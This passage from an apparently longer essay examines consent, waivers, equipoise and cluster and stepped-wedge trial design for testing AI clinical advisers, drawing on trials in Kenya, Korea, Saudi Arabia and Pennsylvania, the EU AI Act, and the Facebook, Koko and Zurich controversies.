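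A Korean trial is a more difficult case. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses four vital signs to estimate the chance that a patient's heart will stop within 24 hours. It alerts staff when the estimate is high, but they don't have to act on it. The trial covered all adults admitted to the general wards of four hospitals over a year, an expected 72,695 people, without asking each one for consent. Kim and colleagues consider the risk minimal because the software works passively within ordinary routines.

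They also designed the trial to detect a 40% fall in cardiac arrests among high-risk patients, from 6.7% to about 4%. Software that could prevent 27 cardiac arrests per 1,000 high-risk patients could also do real damage if it fails, especially since it replaces the hospitals' previous warning scores. Kim and colleagues could reply that a tool with a large expected benefit can still add little risk, because the old scores raised many false alarms and missed real emergencies, and the new software had done well in several earlier studies. That defense depends on the earlier studies, and a vendor with a new AI adviser for primary care may have nothing comparable.

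AI trials vary a good deal in risk. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* rated 114 AI-related trials on its own scale, 62 as low risk, 49 as medium and 3 as high. The sample included only trials with consent documents, so it probably left out many of the safest. Even so, a committee shouldn't assume that a trial is harmless just because the intervention is software.

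Researchers also stretch the word "impracticable." Suppose the network's 300,000 yearly visits come from 100,000 patients, and explaining the trial to each patient takes five minutes. The explanations would take about 8,300 hours, or four full-time staff for a year. That is expensive but clearly possible, and a trial that needed fewer patients would cost less.

A better argument for a waiver is that asking for consent could bias the results. Giraudeau, Caille and colleagues (2012), in *Participant Informed Consent in Cluster Randomized Trials*, warn that giving people complete information can lead to selection bias. If patients learn that their clinic is in the AI arm and the most anxious ones refuse, the two arms no longer contain similar people. They also point out that people sometimes can't avoid an intervention, in which case their consent covers only the use of their data. Nobody can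 opt out of an advertising campaign in their town, for example. But a clinician can switch off an AI adviser for a single patient who refuses it, which weakens the case for a waiver.

Whether a trial meets the condition about rights and welfare depends partly on local law. If a state requires clinics to tell patients when AI contributes to a diagnosis, a trial that hid this from them would violate their rights. Without such a law, the committee has to decide whether patients have a moral right to know.

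### How often researchers ask

*Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 health trials published from 2016 to 2022 in which every group eventually switched to the new intervention. Of the 145 that included a statement about consent, 113 discussed only patients, 10 only health care providers and 22 both. Researchers did not obtain patients' consent in 55 (41%) of the 135 trials that reported on it, and 13 of those 55 gave no reason.

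The review doesn't show that these waivers were wrong, since most of the trials tested changes to a whole clinic or to how staff worked, and few tested a treatment for patients. But only 10 of the 160 trials used only data that the health system already collected. If researchers in the others were already approaching patients to collect data, asking for consent at the same time would often have been practicable.

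Consent is more common in trials generally. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, which surveyed trials of treatments in ordinary practice from 2014 to 2019, found that 85% obtained consent and 7% reported a waiver or no consent. The reasons researchers gave for not asking did not meet the minimum criteria in international guidance. Few of these researchers had tried a compromise, such as letting patients opt out.

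### Opt-out, public notice and debriefing in the 20 clinics

The network has about 100 clinicians. The researchers can explain the trial to all of them in a few meetings and collect signed forms, so there is no good case for waiving their consent.

The researchers could use an opt-out for patients. Everyone would get a short notice at check-in explaining that an AI system may advise the clinician, that chance decides whether it does, and that patients who object can tell the front desk. If a patient objects, the clinician would switch the adviser off and the researchers would leave out that patient's records. An opt-out is cheap, and it should distort the sample less than written consent if few people object. But silence is poor evidence of agreement, because some patients won't have read the notice. If half of the 100,000 patients read it and 4% of all patients would refuse if they knew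 about the trial, 2,000 people opt out and another 2,000 take part against their wishes. An opt-out also doesn't meet the usual American consent requirements, so a committee there would probably still have to waive or alter them.

With public notice alone, the network puts up posters and announces the trial on its website and in the local newspaper. Patients who object can go to a clinic outside the network, if there is one nearby. American regulators accept something similar for certain emergency trials in which patients may be unconscious, provided researchers consult the community and announce the trial publicly. Most primary care patients can be asked for consent, so that justification doesn't apply to the network. Posters would be more useful alongside the opt-out.

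Debriefing patients afterward can't make up for the missing choice, but it would let them withdraw their data, complain, or see another doctor if the clinician had ignored a warning from the adviser. Seeing another doctor is an option only if the researchers write soon after the visit rather than at publication. Debriefing is most useful when advance notice would change the behavior under study. That reason for waiting is weak here, because the clinicians already know about the adviser and the patients don't have to do anything differently.

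The network should therefore get patients' written consent if researchers plan to phone them, since the researchers could ask for it on the call. If the researchers use only records, an opt-out is probably enough, provided an independent group has checked the adviser for dangerous mistakes. A complete waiver is hard to justify when an opt-out would be so easy to offer.

### Facebook, Koko and Zurich

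Three disputes show what can happen when researchers or companies don't ask for consent. Only the Koko dispute involved anything close to AI advice, but critics made similar complaints in all three.

In Facebook's emotion experiment, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012, randomly choosing some to see fewer of their friends' positive posts and others to see fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words and more negative ones, but the change was only about one word in a thousand. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, said the company had wanted to investigate the common worry that friends' good news makes people feel left out. After the outcry, he apologized for how the paper had described the research and conceded that its benefits might not have justified all the anxiety it caused. Meyer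 argued at the time that an ethics committee could properly have approved the study with a waiver. Critics replied that nobody had screened out children or people with depression.

Koko runs an online service where people describe their troubles and other users reply with support. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, which the human helpers could edit, send or discard. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half. But Morris said the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, and that Koko had withdrawn the feature.

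Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris answered that nobody had unknowingly chatted with an AI, that helpers chose whether to use the feature, and that everyone knew about it while it was running. The announcement had suggested that recipients found out only later. If Morris is right, recipients weren't deceived about the AI, though knowing about a feature doesn't amount to agreeing to be in a study of it. Because helpers chose when to use the AI, the comparison wasn't a randomized trial, and the better ratings may partly reflect which helpers used it.

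The University of Zurich study is the hardest of the three to defend. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that researchers used more than a dozen accounts to post over 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including rape survivors and a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. The researchers also used AI to guess users' age, race, gender, location and politics from their past posts so that it could tailor its arguments. The forum's rules require people to disclose AI-generated posts, but neither its users nor its moderators knew about the study until the researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025.

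The researchers argued that the subject's importance to society made it crucial to do the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules." The moderators filed an ethics complaint, and Reddit said it would make formal legal demands. According to the university, its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but could not force them to. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

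Sen and colleagues compare studies like the Zurich one to medical challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy people. Research on covert AI persuasion can serve a very valuable purpose, since someone has to find out how well it works before propagandists do. But the Zurich study had neither the consent nor the careful monitoring that Miller and Brody require for challenge studies. Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals told New Scientist, according to The Week, that the researchers had "needed to lie to the LLM to claim the participants had given consent."

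### Which wrongs come from the research

Critics of the three studies often treated lack of consent as the whole problem. The table separates it from the other complaints and shows which complaints would remain if the company or researchers had used the same system on everyone without studying it.

| Complaint | Facebook | Koko | Zurich | Without a study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People didn't consent to research | Yes, apart from a general data policy | Helpers chose the tool; recipients probably didn't agree to a study | Yes | Gone, though people still haven't agreed to the exposure |
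| Deception | Users didn't know their feeds had changed | Depends on what recipients knew | Yes, including false identities | Remains |
| Vulnerable people | Probably some | Yes, people seeking support | Probably some | Remains |
| Broken community rules | No | No clear breach | Yes | Remains |

Most of the complaints would apply even if there had been no experiment. If an advertiser had run the Zurich bots and measured nothing, it would still have deceived people with bots posing as rape survivors and broken the forum's rules. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that users of the forum would no longer trust that they were talking to people. A covert advertising campaign would damage that trust in the same way. If Koko had simply given the drafting tool to every helper, people in distress would still have received machine-written sympathy, and those who didn't know might still have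 felt betrayed when they found out.

This gives Meyer some support, since it suggests that people are often angry about a practice and direct their anger at the experiment. But studying people without asking still wrongs them, because it uses their reactions for a purpose they may not share. Researchers have particular reason to avoid this because they depend on the public's willingness to take part. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, told New Scientist that academics should hold themselves to higher standards at a time when so many people criticize technology companies for ignoring autonomy.

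The first question is whether a practice would be wrong even without a study. If it would, consent to the study is rarely enough to fix it, and a waiver can't fix it at all. The clinics' AI adviser is different because it needn't deceive anyone. The main objection to testing it secretly would be the lack of consent, which the network can largely fix by asking for it.

### Whether terms of service count as consent

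The paper on the emotion experiment cited Facebook's data use policy as consent. The policy was a poor substitute, partly because it did not list "research" as a possible use of people's data when the experiment took place. Kashmir Hill reported in *Forbes* in 2014 that Facebook added the word only in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

Even better-worded terms of service would usually fall short of the Belmont Report's requirements for information, comprehension and voluntariness. Terms of service describe everything the company might do rather than the particular study, few people read them, and refusing them means losing the whole service. That loss matters more the harder the service is to avoid. The Common Rule requires that people be able to decline a study without losing benefits to which they are otherwise entitled, which a single "I agree" button doesn't allow.

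Users accept constant changes to a website, and nobody wants a consent form for every change of font, so terms of service are adequate for trivial tests. But those tests are acceptable because they are trivial, and a committee could waive consent for the same reason, so the terms add almost nothing. If a company instead shows users a short, separate notice about one study and lets them say no while keeping their account, it has asked for consent.

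Agreement to rules can even count against researchers. People who joined r/changemyview did so under rules that banned undisclosed AI, so they had more reason than most internet users to expect that a person was writing to them. In the clinics, patients may have signed a registration form that lets the network use their records to improve its services. That might cover counting how many return with the same complaint, but it is hard to read as consent to randomizing how their doctors get advice.

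### Calling a trial quality improvement

Hospitals constantly try to improve their own services, and they can't treat every new checklist as research. Weijer and colleagues accept that projects meant only to improve local services generally aren't research and may not need an ethics committee. They say this exception doesn't cover cluster-randomized trials, which are clearly designed to produce general knowledge even when they test a quality improvement program.

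In practice, calling a trial like the network's "quality improvement" can keep it from reaching a review committee, though a university team that planned to publish would have a harder time using the label. Korom and colleagues called their comparison of visits at Penda a quality improvement study, though they published it for readers everywhere. The label alone doesn't mean that nobody reviewed the study, but it is a poor guide to the risk to patients, which depends on the software and how clinicians use it.

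The distinction also gives organizations a reason to keep their results private, because they can then more easily claim that they meant only to improve their own service. The patients bear the same risk, but nobody outside the organization learns from the results.

*Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* defends a lighter approach, arguing that the Ottawa Statement fits badly when researchers only evaluate a program that someone else has chosen. If every site will get the program anyway but they can't all get it at once, randomizing the order raises little ethical difficulty. This seems right about the risk of the program, which the researchers didn't create. It doesn't cover phone calls to patients or grades for clinicians' notes, which wouldn't happen without the study. It also doesn't help the network's director, who hasn't yet decided to install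 the adviser.

A better solution is to make review easier for low-risk studies, so that organizations have less reason to avoid it. Weijer and colleagues recommend close scrutiny of trials that carry substantial risk or involve vulnerable people, and a quicker review for the rest. Patients would probably benefit more from a committee that approved the network's opt-out in a week than from a long dispute over whether the trial is research.

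### The European rule for real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act instead bases its consent rule on the kind of AI system, whether or not anyone calls the test research. According to the text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the act generally exempts testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* describes the rule before a 2026 amendment. A company may test a high-risk system on real people outside a regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing program) only if they consent. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, when asking would prevent the test. In that case the test must have no negative effect on the subjects, and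 the company must delete their data. The company must also submit a plan to the national regulator. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan is approved, unless national law forbids approval by silence. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* sets out what people must learn before they agree, including the purpose of the test, how long it will last, any inconvenience, and how to ask for a recommendation to be reversed or ignored. They also get a copy of the consent form. European Commission's *Recital 141* adds that this consent is separate from any consent people give to the use of their personal data, so a company can't count one as the other.

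Article 3 of the act defines a subject of such a test as a person "who participates in testing." This leaves some of the same doubt as the Ottawa Statement about whether a patient is a subject when their doctor reads the advice. The patient probably is, because the right to have a recommendation reversed makes most sense for the person it is about, and a clinician can already ignore it.

Article 60 originally covered only a list of sensitive uses, in areas such as education, employment and public benefits. The European Union's amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, extended it to high-risk AI in products, including medical devices, that are regulated under certain other EU laws, which still apply. The amendment did not change Article 61's consent requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives August 2, 2026, as the date the wider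 testing rules began to apply.

The same amendment postponed most of the act's other duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products. It also postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how strictly regulators can enforce the consent rule before then.

The act doesn't require consent for ordinary deployment. Suppose a company has built an AI adviser that helps officials decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. If the company tests the adviser on real claims before putting it on the market, Article 61 requires it to get the claimants' consent. Once the adviser is on the market, a welfare agency can use it on every claimant without asking. The act will eventually require the agency to tell claimants that it uses such a system, but it won't give them a right to refuse. Article 60 covers only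 tests before release, so it wouldn't require consent if the agency later ran a randomized trial to find out whether the adviser made officials' decisions better or worse, though national research rules might.

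## Trials that randomize clinics or clinicians instead of patients

An official who reads an AI system's advice on one welfare claim may remember it when deciding the next. If the next claimant is in the control arm, the advice can then influence a decision that was supposed to be made without it. Researchers call this contamination. It makes the two arms more alike, so the AI appears to do less good, or less harm, than it does.

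Clinicians seem to learn from AI advice. In the earlier study at Penda, they triggered fewer red warnings as they got used to the AI. A clinician who has learned to check a baby's heart rate will presumably keep checking it when the software is off.

The Penda trial therefore randomized 103 clinical officers instead of their patients. Agweyu and colleagues thought clinicians couldn't realistically alternate between working with the AI and without it, so each clinician stayed in one arm throughout. Randomizing clinicians made this a cluster-randomized trial, which randomly assigns groups instead of individuals. Each clinician's patients formed a cluster.

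Other trials randomize whole clinics, schools or towns, sometimes because they can't randomize individuals. For example, AI software that reorders the queue in a clinic's waiting room can't do so for only half the people waiting. Some software can also only be turned on or off for a whole site, though the vendor may be able to change that.

Randomizing clinicians reduced contamination at Penda but didn't eliminate it. Clinicians in the control arm couldn't open the AI with their own logins, but they shared buildings with colleagues who could, and may have picked up habits from them. In addition, 306 patients saw clinicians from both arms, and there were 45 recorded violations after a configuration error gave some control clinicians access to the AI. Randomizing whole clinics would have kept the two groups of clinicians apart but left only 16 clinics to compare.

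### What clustering costs

Patients of the same clinician tend to have more similar outcomes than patients chosen at random, because they share the clinician's skills and habits and often live in the same area. If nearly all of one clinician's patients do well, that partly reflects the clinician rather than the AI. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if patients of the same clinician are no more alike than other patients and 1 if each clinician's patients all have the same outcome.

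Let m be the number of patients in a cluster, and let each patient's outcome have variance σ². If the outcomes were independent, the variance of the cluster's average would be σ²/m. Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of patients, so the variance is

(mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²) / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the number of patients a cluster-randomized trial needs for each patient in an equally informative trial that randomizes individuals.

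The main analysis at Penda covered 9,347 patients, or about 91 per clinician. If ρ were 0.02, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 90 × 0.02 = 2.8, and those patients would provide as much information as about 3,340 individually randomized ones. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. At that value, the same patients would provide as much information as about 6,200 individually randomized ones, nearly twice as many.

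Each additional patient from the same clinician adds less information. As m grows, the information from one cluster approaches that of 1/ρ independent patients. With a ρ of 0.02, even thousands of patients from one clinician can't provide more information than 50 independent patients. To learn much more, researchers have to recruit more clinicians.

Contamination also increases the number of patients a trial needs. If the control arm picks up a fraction c of the AI's effect, the trial has to detect a difference only 1 − c times as large as the true one, which takes about 1/(1 − c)² times as many patients. With a design effect of 2.8, randomizing individuals still takes fewer patients than randomizing clusters unless contamination exceeds about 40%. With a design effect of 1.5, the threshold is about 18%. The share of red warnings at Penda fell by 22% in relative terms, which is a crude guide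 to how much clinicians learned, so the two designs may have needed similar numbers of patients there.

A contaminated trial underestimates the size of the effect, and enrolling more patients doesn't correct that. A clinic could reject a useful adviser as a result.

### Why researchers have to justify the design

Randomizing clusters means exposing more people to learn the same amount. If the intracluster correlation (ρ) was 0.02 and contamination wasn't a concern, the Penda trial could have provided as much information with about 6,000 fewer patients by randomizing individuals. Roughly half of those 6,000 were in the AI group. If the AI had seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the cluster design would have led to about three more serious injuries.

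On Freedman's view, the extra patients all get care that competent experts could recommend, so the trial's size alone wrongs nobody. Emanuel and colleagues' requirement that researchers minimize risks is a better basis for objecting to the trial's size. The Common Rule has a similar requirement, which a committee fails to enforce if it approves a cluster design without a good reason.

*Cluster-Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* recommends that researchers assume individual randomization is better, then show why their case is different. It also recommends that they justify the size of the unit, such as randomizing whole hospitals when they could randomize intensive care units. In practice, many researchers don't explain their choice. They gave explicit reasons for both randomizing clusters and introducing the intervention in stages in only 64 of the 160 trials in *Identifying ethical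 issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*.

In the Ottawa Statement, Weijer and colleagues accept several reasons for cluster randomization, including avoiding contamination, lower cost and administrative convenience. Convenience seems too easy a reason for exposing thousands more people, and committees may find it hard to check. One reason Weijer and colleagues reject is the mistaken belief that cluster randomization removes the need for consent. A short version for researchers and committees, *Ottawa Statement on the ethical design and conduct of cluster randomised trials* (Taljaard, Weijer and colleagues, 2013), warns against using the design in "a veiled attempt to sidestep the requirements for informed consent." Vendors and clinics could easily make the same mistake about consent with AI, because it can seem too late to ask anyone once the software is on for a whole clinic.

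Researchers can sometimes avoid randomizing groups. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. For each patient, the health worker drafted a care plan, got feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics assessed the plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced. This design compares two plans for the same patient, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison, and no patient has to go without the AI's feedback.

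But each patient can follow only one plan, so comparing first drafts with revised plans can't show whether the revisions made people healthier. Contamination also remains possible, because health workers may write better first drafts as they learn from the AI, or worse ones if they expect it to catch their mistakes.

### What a director can agree to

A 19-member panel agreed on the Ottawa Statement's 15 recommendations. Its criteria for who counts as a participant can leave out the patients of a clinician who receives an intervention. Weijer and colleagues argue that a trial of a training program for doctors doesn't jeopardize patients' welfare, because the doctors must still act in each patient's interests and meet professional standards.

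This argument is weaker for AI advice, because a loyal clinician may still fail to recognize a bad suggestion. At Penda, the reviewing physicians judged about 4% of the red warnings they examined to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians often misjudged which warnings to follow. Weijer and colleagues count patients as participants when a trial changes how a health system delivers care, and an AI adviser is arguably closer to that than to a training course. If patients in the AI arm count as participants, patients in the control arm do too, because the trial may affect their interests by withholding something from them.

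Researchers who randomize clinics usually approach a director first. Weijer and colleagues call the director a gatekeeper, a term that also covers school principals and local councils. They hold that gatekeepers may not consent on behalf of the people in the groups being randomized. Someone can properly consent for another person only if that person can't decide and the one consenting knows their values well. Most patients can decide for themselves, and a clinic director doesn't know most of them.

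A gatekeeper can give permission for the organization to take part. Researchers should get this permission if the trial may substantially affect the organization and the gatekeeper has legitimate authority. That authority depends on holding a suitable position and on members accepting that the gatekeeper may make this decision. For example, a principal could let researchers test an AI tutor in a school after considering staff time and cost, but the researchers would still need any consent that students and parents are entitled to give. Two county governments and a national commission authorized the Penda trial, and an ethics committee approved it, but the researchers still needed written consent from clinicians and patients.

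A gatekeeper's interests can also conflict with the cluster's. A director who has negotiated a discount with the vendor might agree to a trial that overworked clinics would refuse. Weijer and colleagues therefore recommend consulting the people affected, for instance at public meetings, though researchers don't have to follow every suggestion.

Other gatekeepers may refuse permission because a trial could expose poor care. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, the 2025 citation analysis, lists this as an unsettled problem. A director who refuses both the trial and the AI leaves patients' care unchanged. Refusing the trial but installing the AI anyway is much harder to defend, because patients then bear the AI's risks and nobody learns how it affects them.

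### Equipoise without a doctor's duty

If clinical equipoise rests on a doctor's duty to a patient, it may not seem to apply to many cluster trials, such as those in which a health department tests a policy in whole towns. Even in a trial at a clinic, the researchers may deal only with staff, not patients.

Ariella Binik and colleagues answered this objection in 2011 in *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* by basing equipoise on a duty of the state. Research produces public goods, such as better health care, and depends on citizens who volunteer for it. Those citizens trust the state to protect their interests in return, so the state owes them a duty of care. Ethics committees, which help carry out that duty, must judge a trial before anyone enrolls. No researcher has a relationship with any participant at that point, so even an ordinary drug trial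 needs some protection that doesn't depend on the doctor.

Binik and colleagues illustrate this with a trial that randomly chose which villages in rural Uganda would get group therapy for depression. Therapy had worked in richer countries, but people in these communities were often reluctant to talk directly about sensitive subjects, so experts could reasonably doubt that it would work there. The control villages could still use traditional healers and any other care normally available. Binik and colleagues conclude that the trial could satisfy equipoise even though the researchers weren't the villagers' doctors.

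The argument from trust is weak because it assumes that participants volunteer. In some cluster trials, a committee waives consent and people don't know they are taking part. They haven't placed any trust in the state as research subjects, yet they probably need its protection more than volunteers do. MacKay's account fits them better, because it rests on what a government owes all its residents. London's principle of equal concern also covers them, and it applies even if a private company runs the trial. Equipoise therefore seems to apply to clusters, although the argument from trust doesn't fully support that conclusion.

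Weijer and colleagues hold that which experts have to disagree depends on the question. Public health practitioners are the relevant experts on a vaccination campaign, and policymakers or analysts are the relevant experts on a health policy. Weijer and colleagues also note that the people who bear a risk may not be the ones who benefit. An AI adviser might shorten visits and save a clinic money while causing a few more missed diagnoses. Managers could honestly disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile, but a committee shouldn't accept their disagreement as grounds for a trial if clinicians agree that the adviser is bad for patients.

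*Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* quotes Horn and colleagues, who think that applying equipoise to policy trials is "at once too restrictive and too permissive." Suppose a hospital group has already made an AI adviser its policy, without good evidence. If the policy counts as the standard of care, no trial may withhold it from anyone, so nobody can find out whether it works. If the lack of good evidence is enough for equipoise, researchers could randomly withhold almost any policy from people, including some that clearly protect them. Asking what informed experts would conclude about the policy's effects, whether or not anyone has adopted it, would probably avoid both problems.

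The bioethicist Ruth Macklin has a different worry, about research on how to introduce something that has already worked elsewhere. If a trial had shown that an AI adviser saved lives in Nairobi, it could be wrong to withhold it from rural clinics just to study how to introduce it. Binik and colleagues' discussion of the Ugandan trial suggests the reply that local conditions can make experts uncertain again. But researchers would need a specific reason for doubt, such as unreliable electricity or diseases the AI handles badly, because otherwise they could claim uncertainty about every new place.

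### Gaps in the guidance

Most of the 24 gaps that *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* identifies concern topics other than consent and the identification of participants. Six concern benefits and harms, four the justification of the design, three gatekeepers, and four ethics review, vulnerability or equity. People who had worked on the Statement or its background papers co-wrote 21 of the 53 articles analyzed, so some of the criticism comes from specialists reviewing their own group's work.

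Some researchers turn a treatment for individuals into a local policy, then argue that patients can't avoid it. In one trial, hospitals adopted either restricted or liberal use of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, for all heart surgery patients. Critics reply that each patient still gets a drug, and that calling it a policy makes it easier to skip consent. An AI adviser is also better treated as something done to individuals, because it comments on one patient at a time even if a director switches it on for a whole clinic.

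Another dispute is over how much protection health workers need as research participants. Van der Graaf and colleagues think professional codes already protect health workers' interests, so these workers need less protection than other participants and shouldn't be able to easily refuse a trial meant to improve care. Weijer and Taljaard reply that research can still harm employees by revealing substandard work, as the Penda reviewers' verdicts could have done.

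A third gap concerns bystanders, people who are affected by a trial but aren't participants. When researchers release mosquitoes to study dengue, for example, they affect residents they collect no data from. If an AI's false alarms slow a clinic down, the people in the waiting room are bystanders too, and some may leave without seeing a clinician.

The team behind the Statement is preparing an update, but it doesn't seem to have been published by early December 2026. *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, published in January 2026, called the update forthcoming and described the 2012 version as the only international ethics guidance specific to cluster trials. The changes aren't known yet, but the team plans to sort the gaps into those where consensus is likely, those that need more analysis, those that involve entirely new issues and those outside the Statement's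 scope.

The update may also draw on a wider range of countries. Goldstein et al. (2024) reviewed cluster trials in low- and middle-income countries to inform the update, after earlier calls for those countries to have more say in later versions. This matters because some of the most informative studies of AI advice have taken place in Kenya and Nigeria.

### Choosing the unit in the 20 clinics

The clinic network could randomize visits, its 100 clinicians or its 20 clinics. Suppose patients return within two weeks with the same complaint unresolved or worse after 5% of visits, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%. Without clustering or contamination, they need about 13,500 visits. The table shows how many they need for two values of ρ, assuming for simplicity that ρ is the same for clinicians and clinics.

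| What chance assigns | Visits needed if ρ = 0.005 | Visits needed if ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Single visits | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| 100 clinicians | 41,000 | Impossible |
| 20 clinics | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that no number of visits would be enough, because each cluster has reached its limit of 1/ρ. In practice, ρ is often smaller for larger groups, which would somewhat help trials that randomize clinics. Even so, a trial of 20 whole clinics could easily run for a year, use the adviser in 150,000 visits and fail to answer its question. That size isn't unusual. Weijer and colleagues cite a review of 300 cluster trials with a median of 21 clusters.

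With so few clinics, the arms may also differ by chance. If four of the 20 clinics serve poor neighborhoods, there is a 9% chance that all four end up in the same arm and a 50% chance that they split three to one. The researchers could reduce this risk by pairing similar clinics and tossing a coin within each pair.

Randomizing clinicians within each clinic is a better choice here. In half the clinics, three clinicians would have the adviser and two would not, and in the other half the numbers would be reversed, so every neighborhood would contribute to both arms. This works only if ρ is low, which the researchers should check in the network's old records before enrolling anyone. If ρ is 0.005, they need about seven weeks of visits. A year-long trial would include seven times as many visits but yield only about 40% more information. Running the trial somewhat longer than seven weeks may still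 be worthwhile, because clinicians need time to get used to the adviser.

If ρ is 0.02, the researchers could recruit clinicians from other networks, design the trial to detect only a larger effect, or randomize visits and accept some contamination. They shouldn't run a trial that can't answer the research question, since it would fail the requirement of scientific validity.

Weijer and colleagues also describe a design that gives every clinician some help. Half the clinicians could get the AI's advice about diagnosis and the other half its advice about drugs, with each half serving as the other's control group. Everyone would then hear much the same explanation and know that researchers were watching, so those things couldn't account for a difference between the arms. But a better diagnosis often leads to a better prescription, which would blur the comparison.

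Whichever unit the researchers randomize, the director can give them access to the clinics but can't enroll the clinicians or patients. Some clinicians will probably refuse to take part but will still see patients. At Penda, the researchers had to exclude 570 patients who had agreed to take part because they saw clinicians who hadn't. The network's researchers could avoid wasting patients' time by asking the clinicians first and approaching only the patients of those who agree.

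## Trials in which every group eventually gets the AI

A director who finds an AI adviser promising may not want to randomly assign half the clinics to go without it. A stepped-wedge trial is a compromise in which every clinic starts without the AI and switches to it at a randomly assigned time.

Suppose the network divides a year into five periods of about ten weeks and randomly sorts its 20 clinics into four groups of five. No clinic has the adviser in the first period, and one group switches it on at the start of each later period.

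| Clinics | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (5) | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Group B (5) | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Group C (5) | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Group D (5) | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

Each cell stands for five clinics over one period, or five clinic-periods. Ten cells have the AI and ten don't, so there are 50 clinic-periods with it and 50 without. A parallel trial, in which ten clinics used the AI all year and the other ten never did, would have the same totals. At about 3,000 visits per clinic-period, clinics in either trial would use the AI in about 150,000 visits.

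### Telling the AI's effect from the passage of time

In the parallel trial, both arms run for the whole year. In the stepped-wedge trial, the clinic-periods with AI fall on average in period 4 and those without it in period 2. If the share of patients who come back with the same complaint drops by 0.2 percentage points every period because the network is hiring better staff, an AI that has no effect would seem to cut that share by 0.4 points.

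The analysis therefore has to separate three things: how each clinic usually does, how all clinics do in a given period, and what the AI adds. The usual model for the outcome in clinic c and period t is

y = α(c) + β(t) + θx + chance variation,

where α(c) is the clinic's usual level, β(t) is the change common to all clinics in that period, and x is 1 if the clinic has the AI and 0 if it doesn't. The AI's effect is θ. Suppose that between periods 1 and 2 the rate falls from 5.0% to 4.2% in Group A and from 5.0% to 4.8% everywhere else. The other clinics show that 0.2 points of the fall would have happened anyway, which leaves 0.6 for the AI.

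Adjusting for time can overturn a result. *The Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trial*, a talk for a US research network by the statistician Monica Taljaard and the bioethicist David Magnus (2022), includes an analysis in which the odds ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.97) before the adjustment and 1.22 (0.73 to 2.06) afterward. An apparently clear effect became an estimate in the opposite direction, too imprecise to support any conclusion.

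*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used a simple scoring rule rather than machine learning, but it advised staff much as an AI system would. Five wards switched to the alert at each step. The raw death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with the alert and 3.1% without, according to Critical Care Reviews. After adjustment, however, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert.

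The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the pandemic began partway through. Among patients admitted while their ward had the alert, 11.8% had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. Sicker patients in the later periods could easily have hidden a real benefit, which an adjustment for time is meant to reveal. But the unadjusted death counts don't show that the alert saved lives, so that claim depends on the statistical model being right. The hospitals would have had less to adjust for if half the wards had kept the alert hidden throughout the pandemic.

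### A cancer trial with the same schedule

A trial in cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania followed almost the same timetable as the one in the table. The trial, reported in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020), aimed to get clinicians to talk to more of their seriously ill patients about prognosis and what the patients wanted from treatment. A machine-learning model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians received a weekly list of up to six of their highest-risk patients, a text message on the morning of each appointment, and an email comparing their record with their colleagues'.

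The researchers sorted nine clinics into eight groups. All the clinics spent the first four weeks without the new system, and then two groups switched to it every four weeks. In clinics that had not yet switched, the model ran without displaying its results, so the researchers could identify the same kind of high-risk patient before and after the switch. An ethics committee waived consent because the trial evaluated a health system's own initiative and posed minimal risk.

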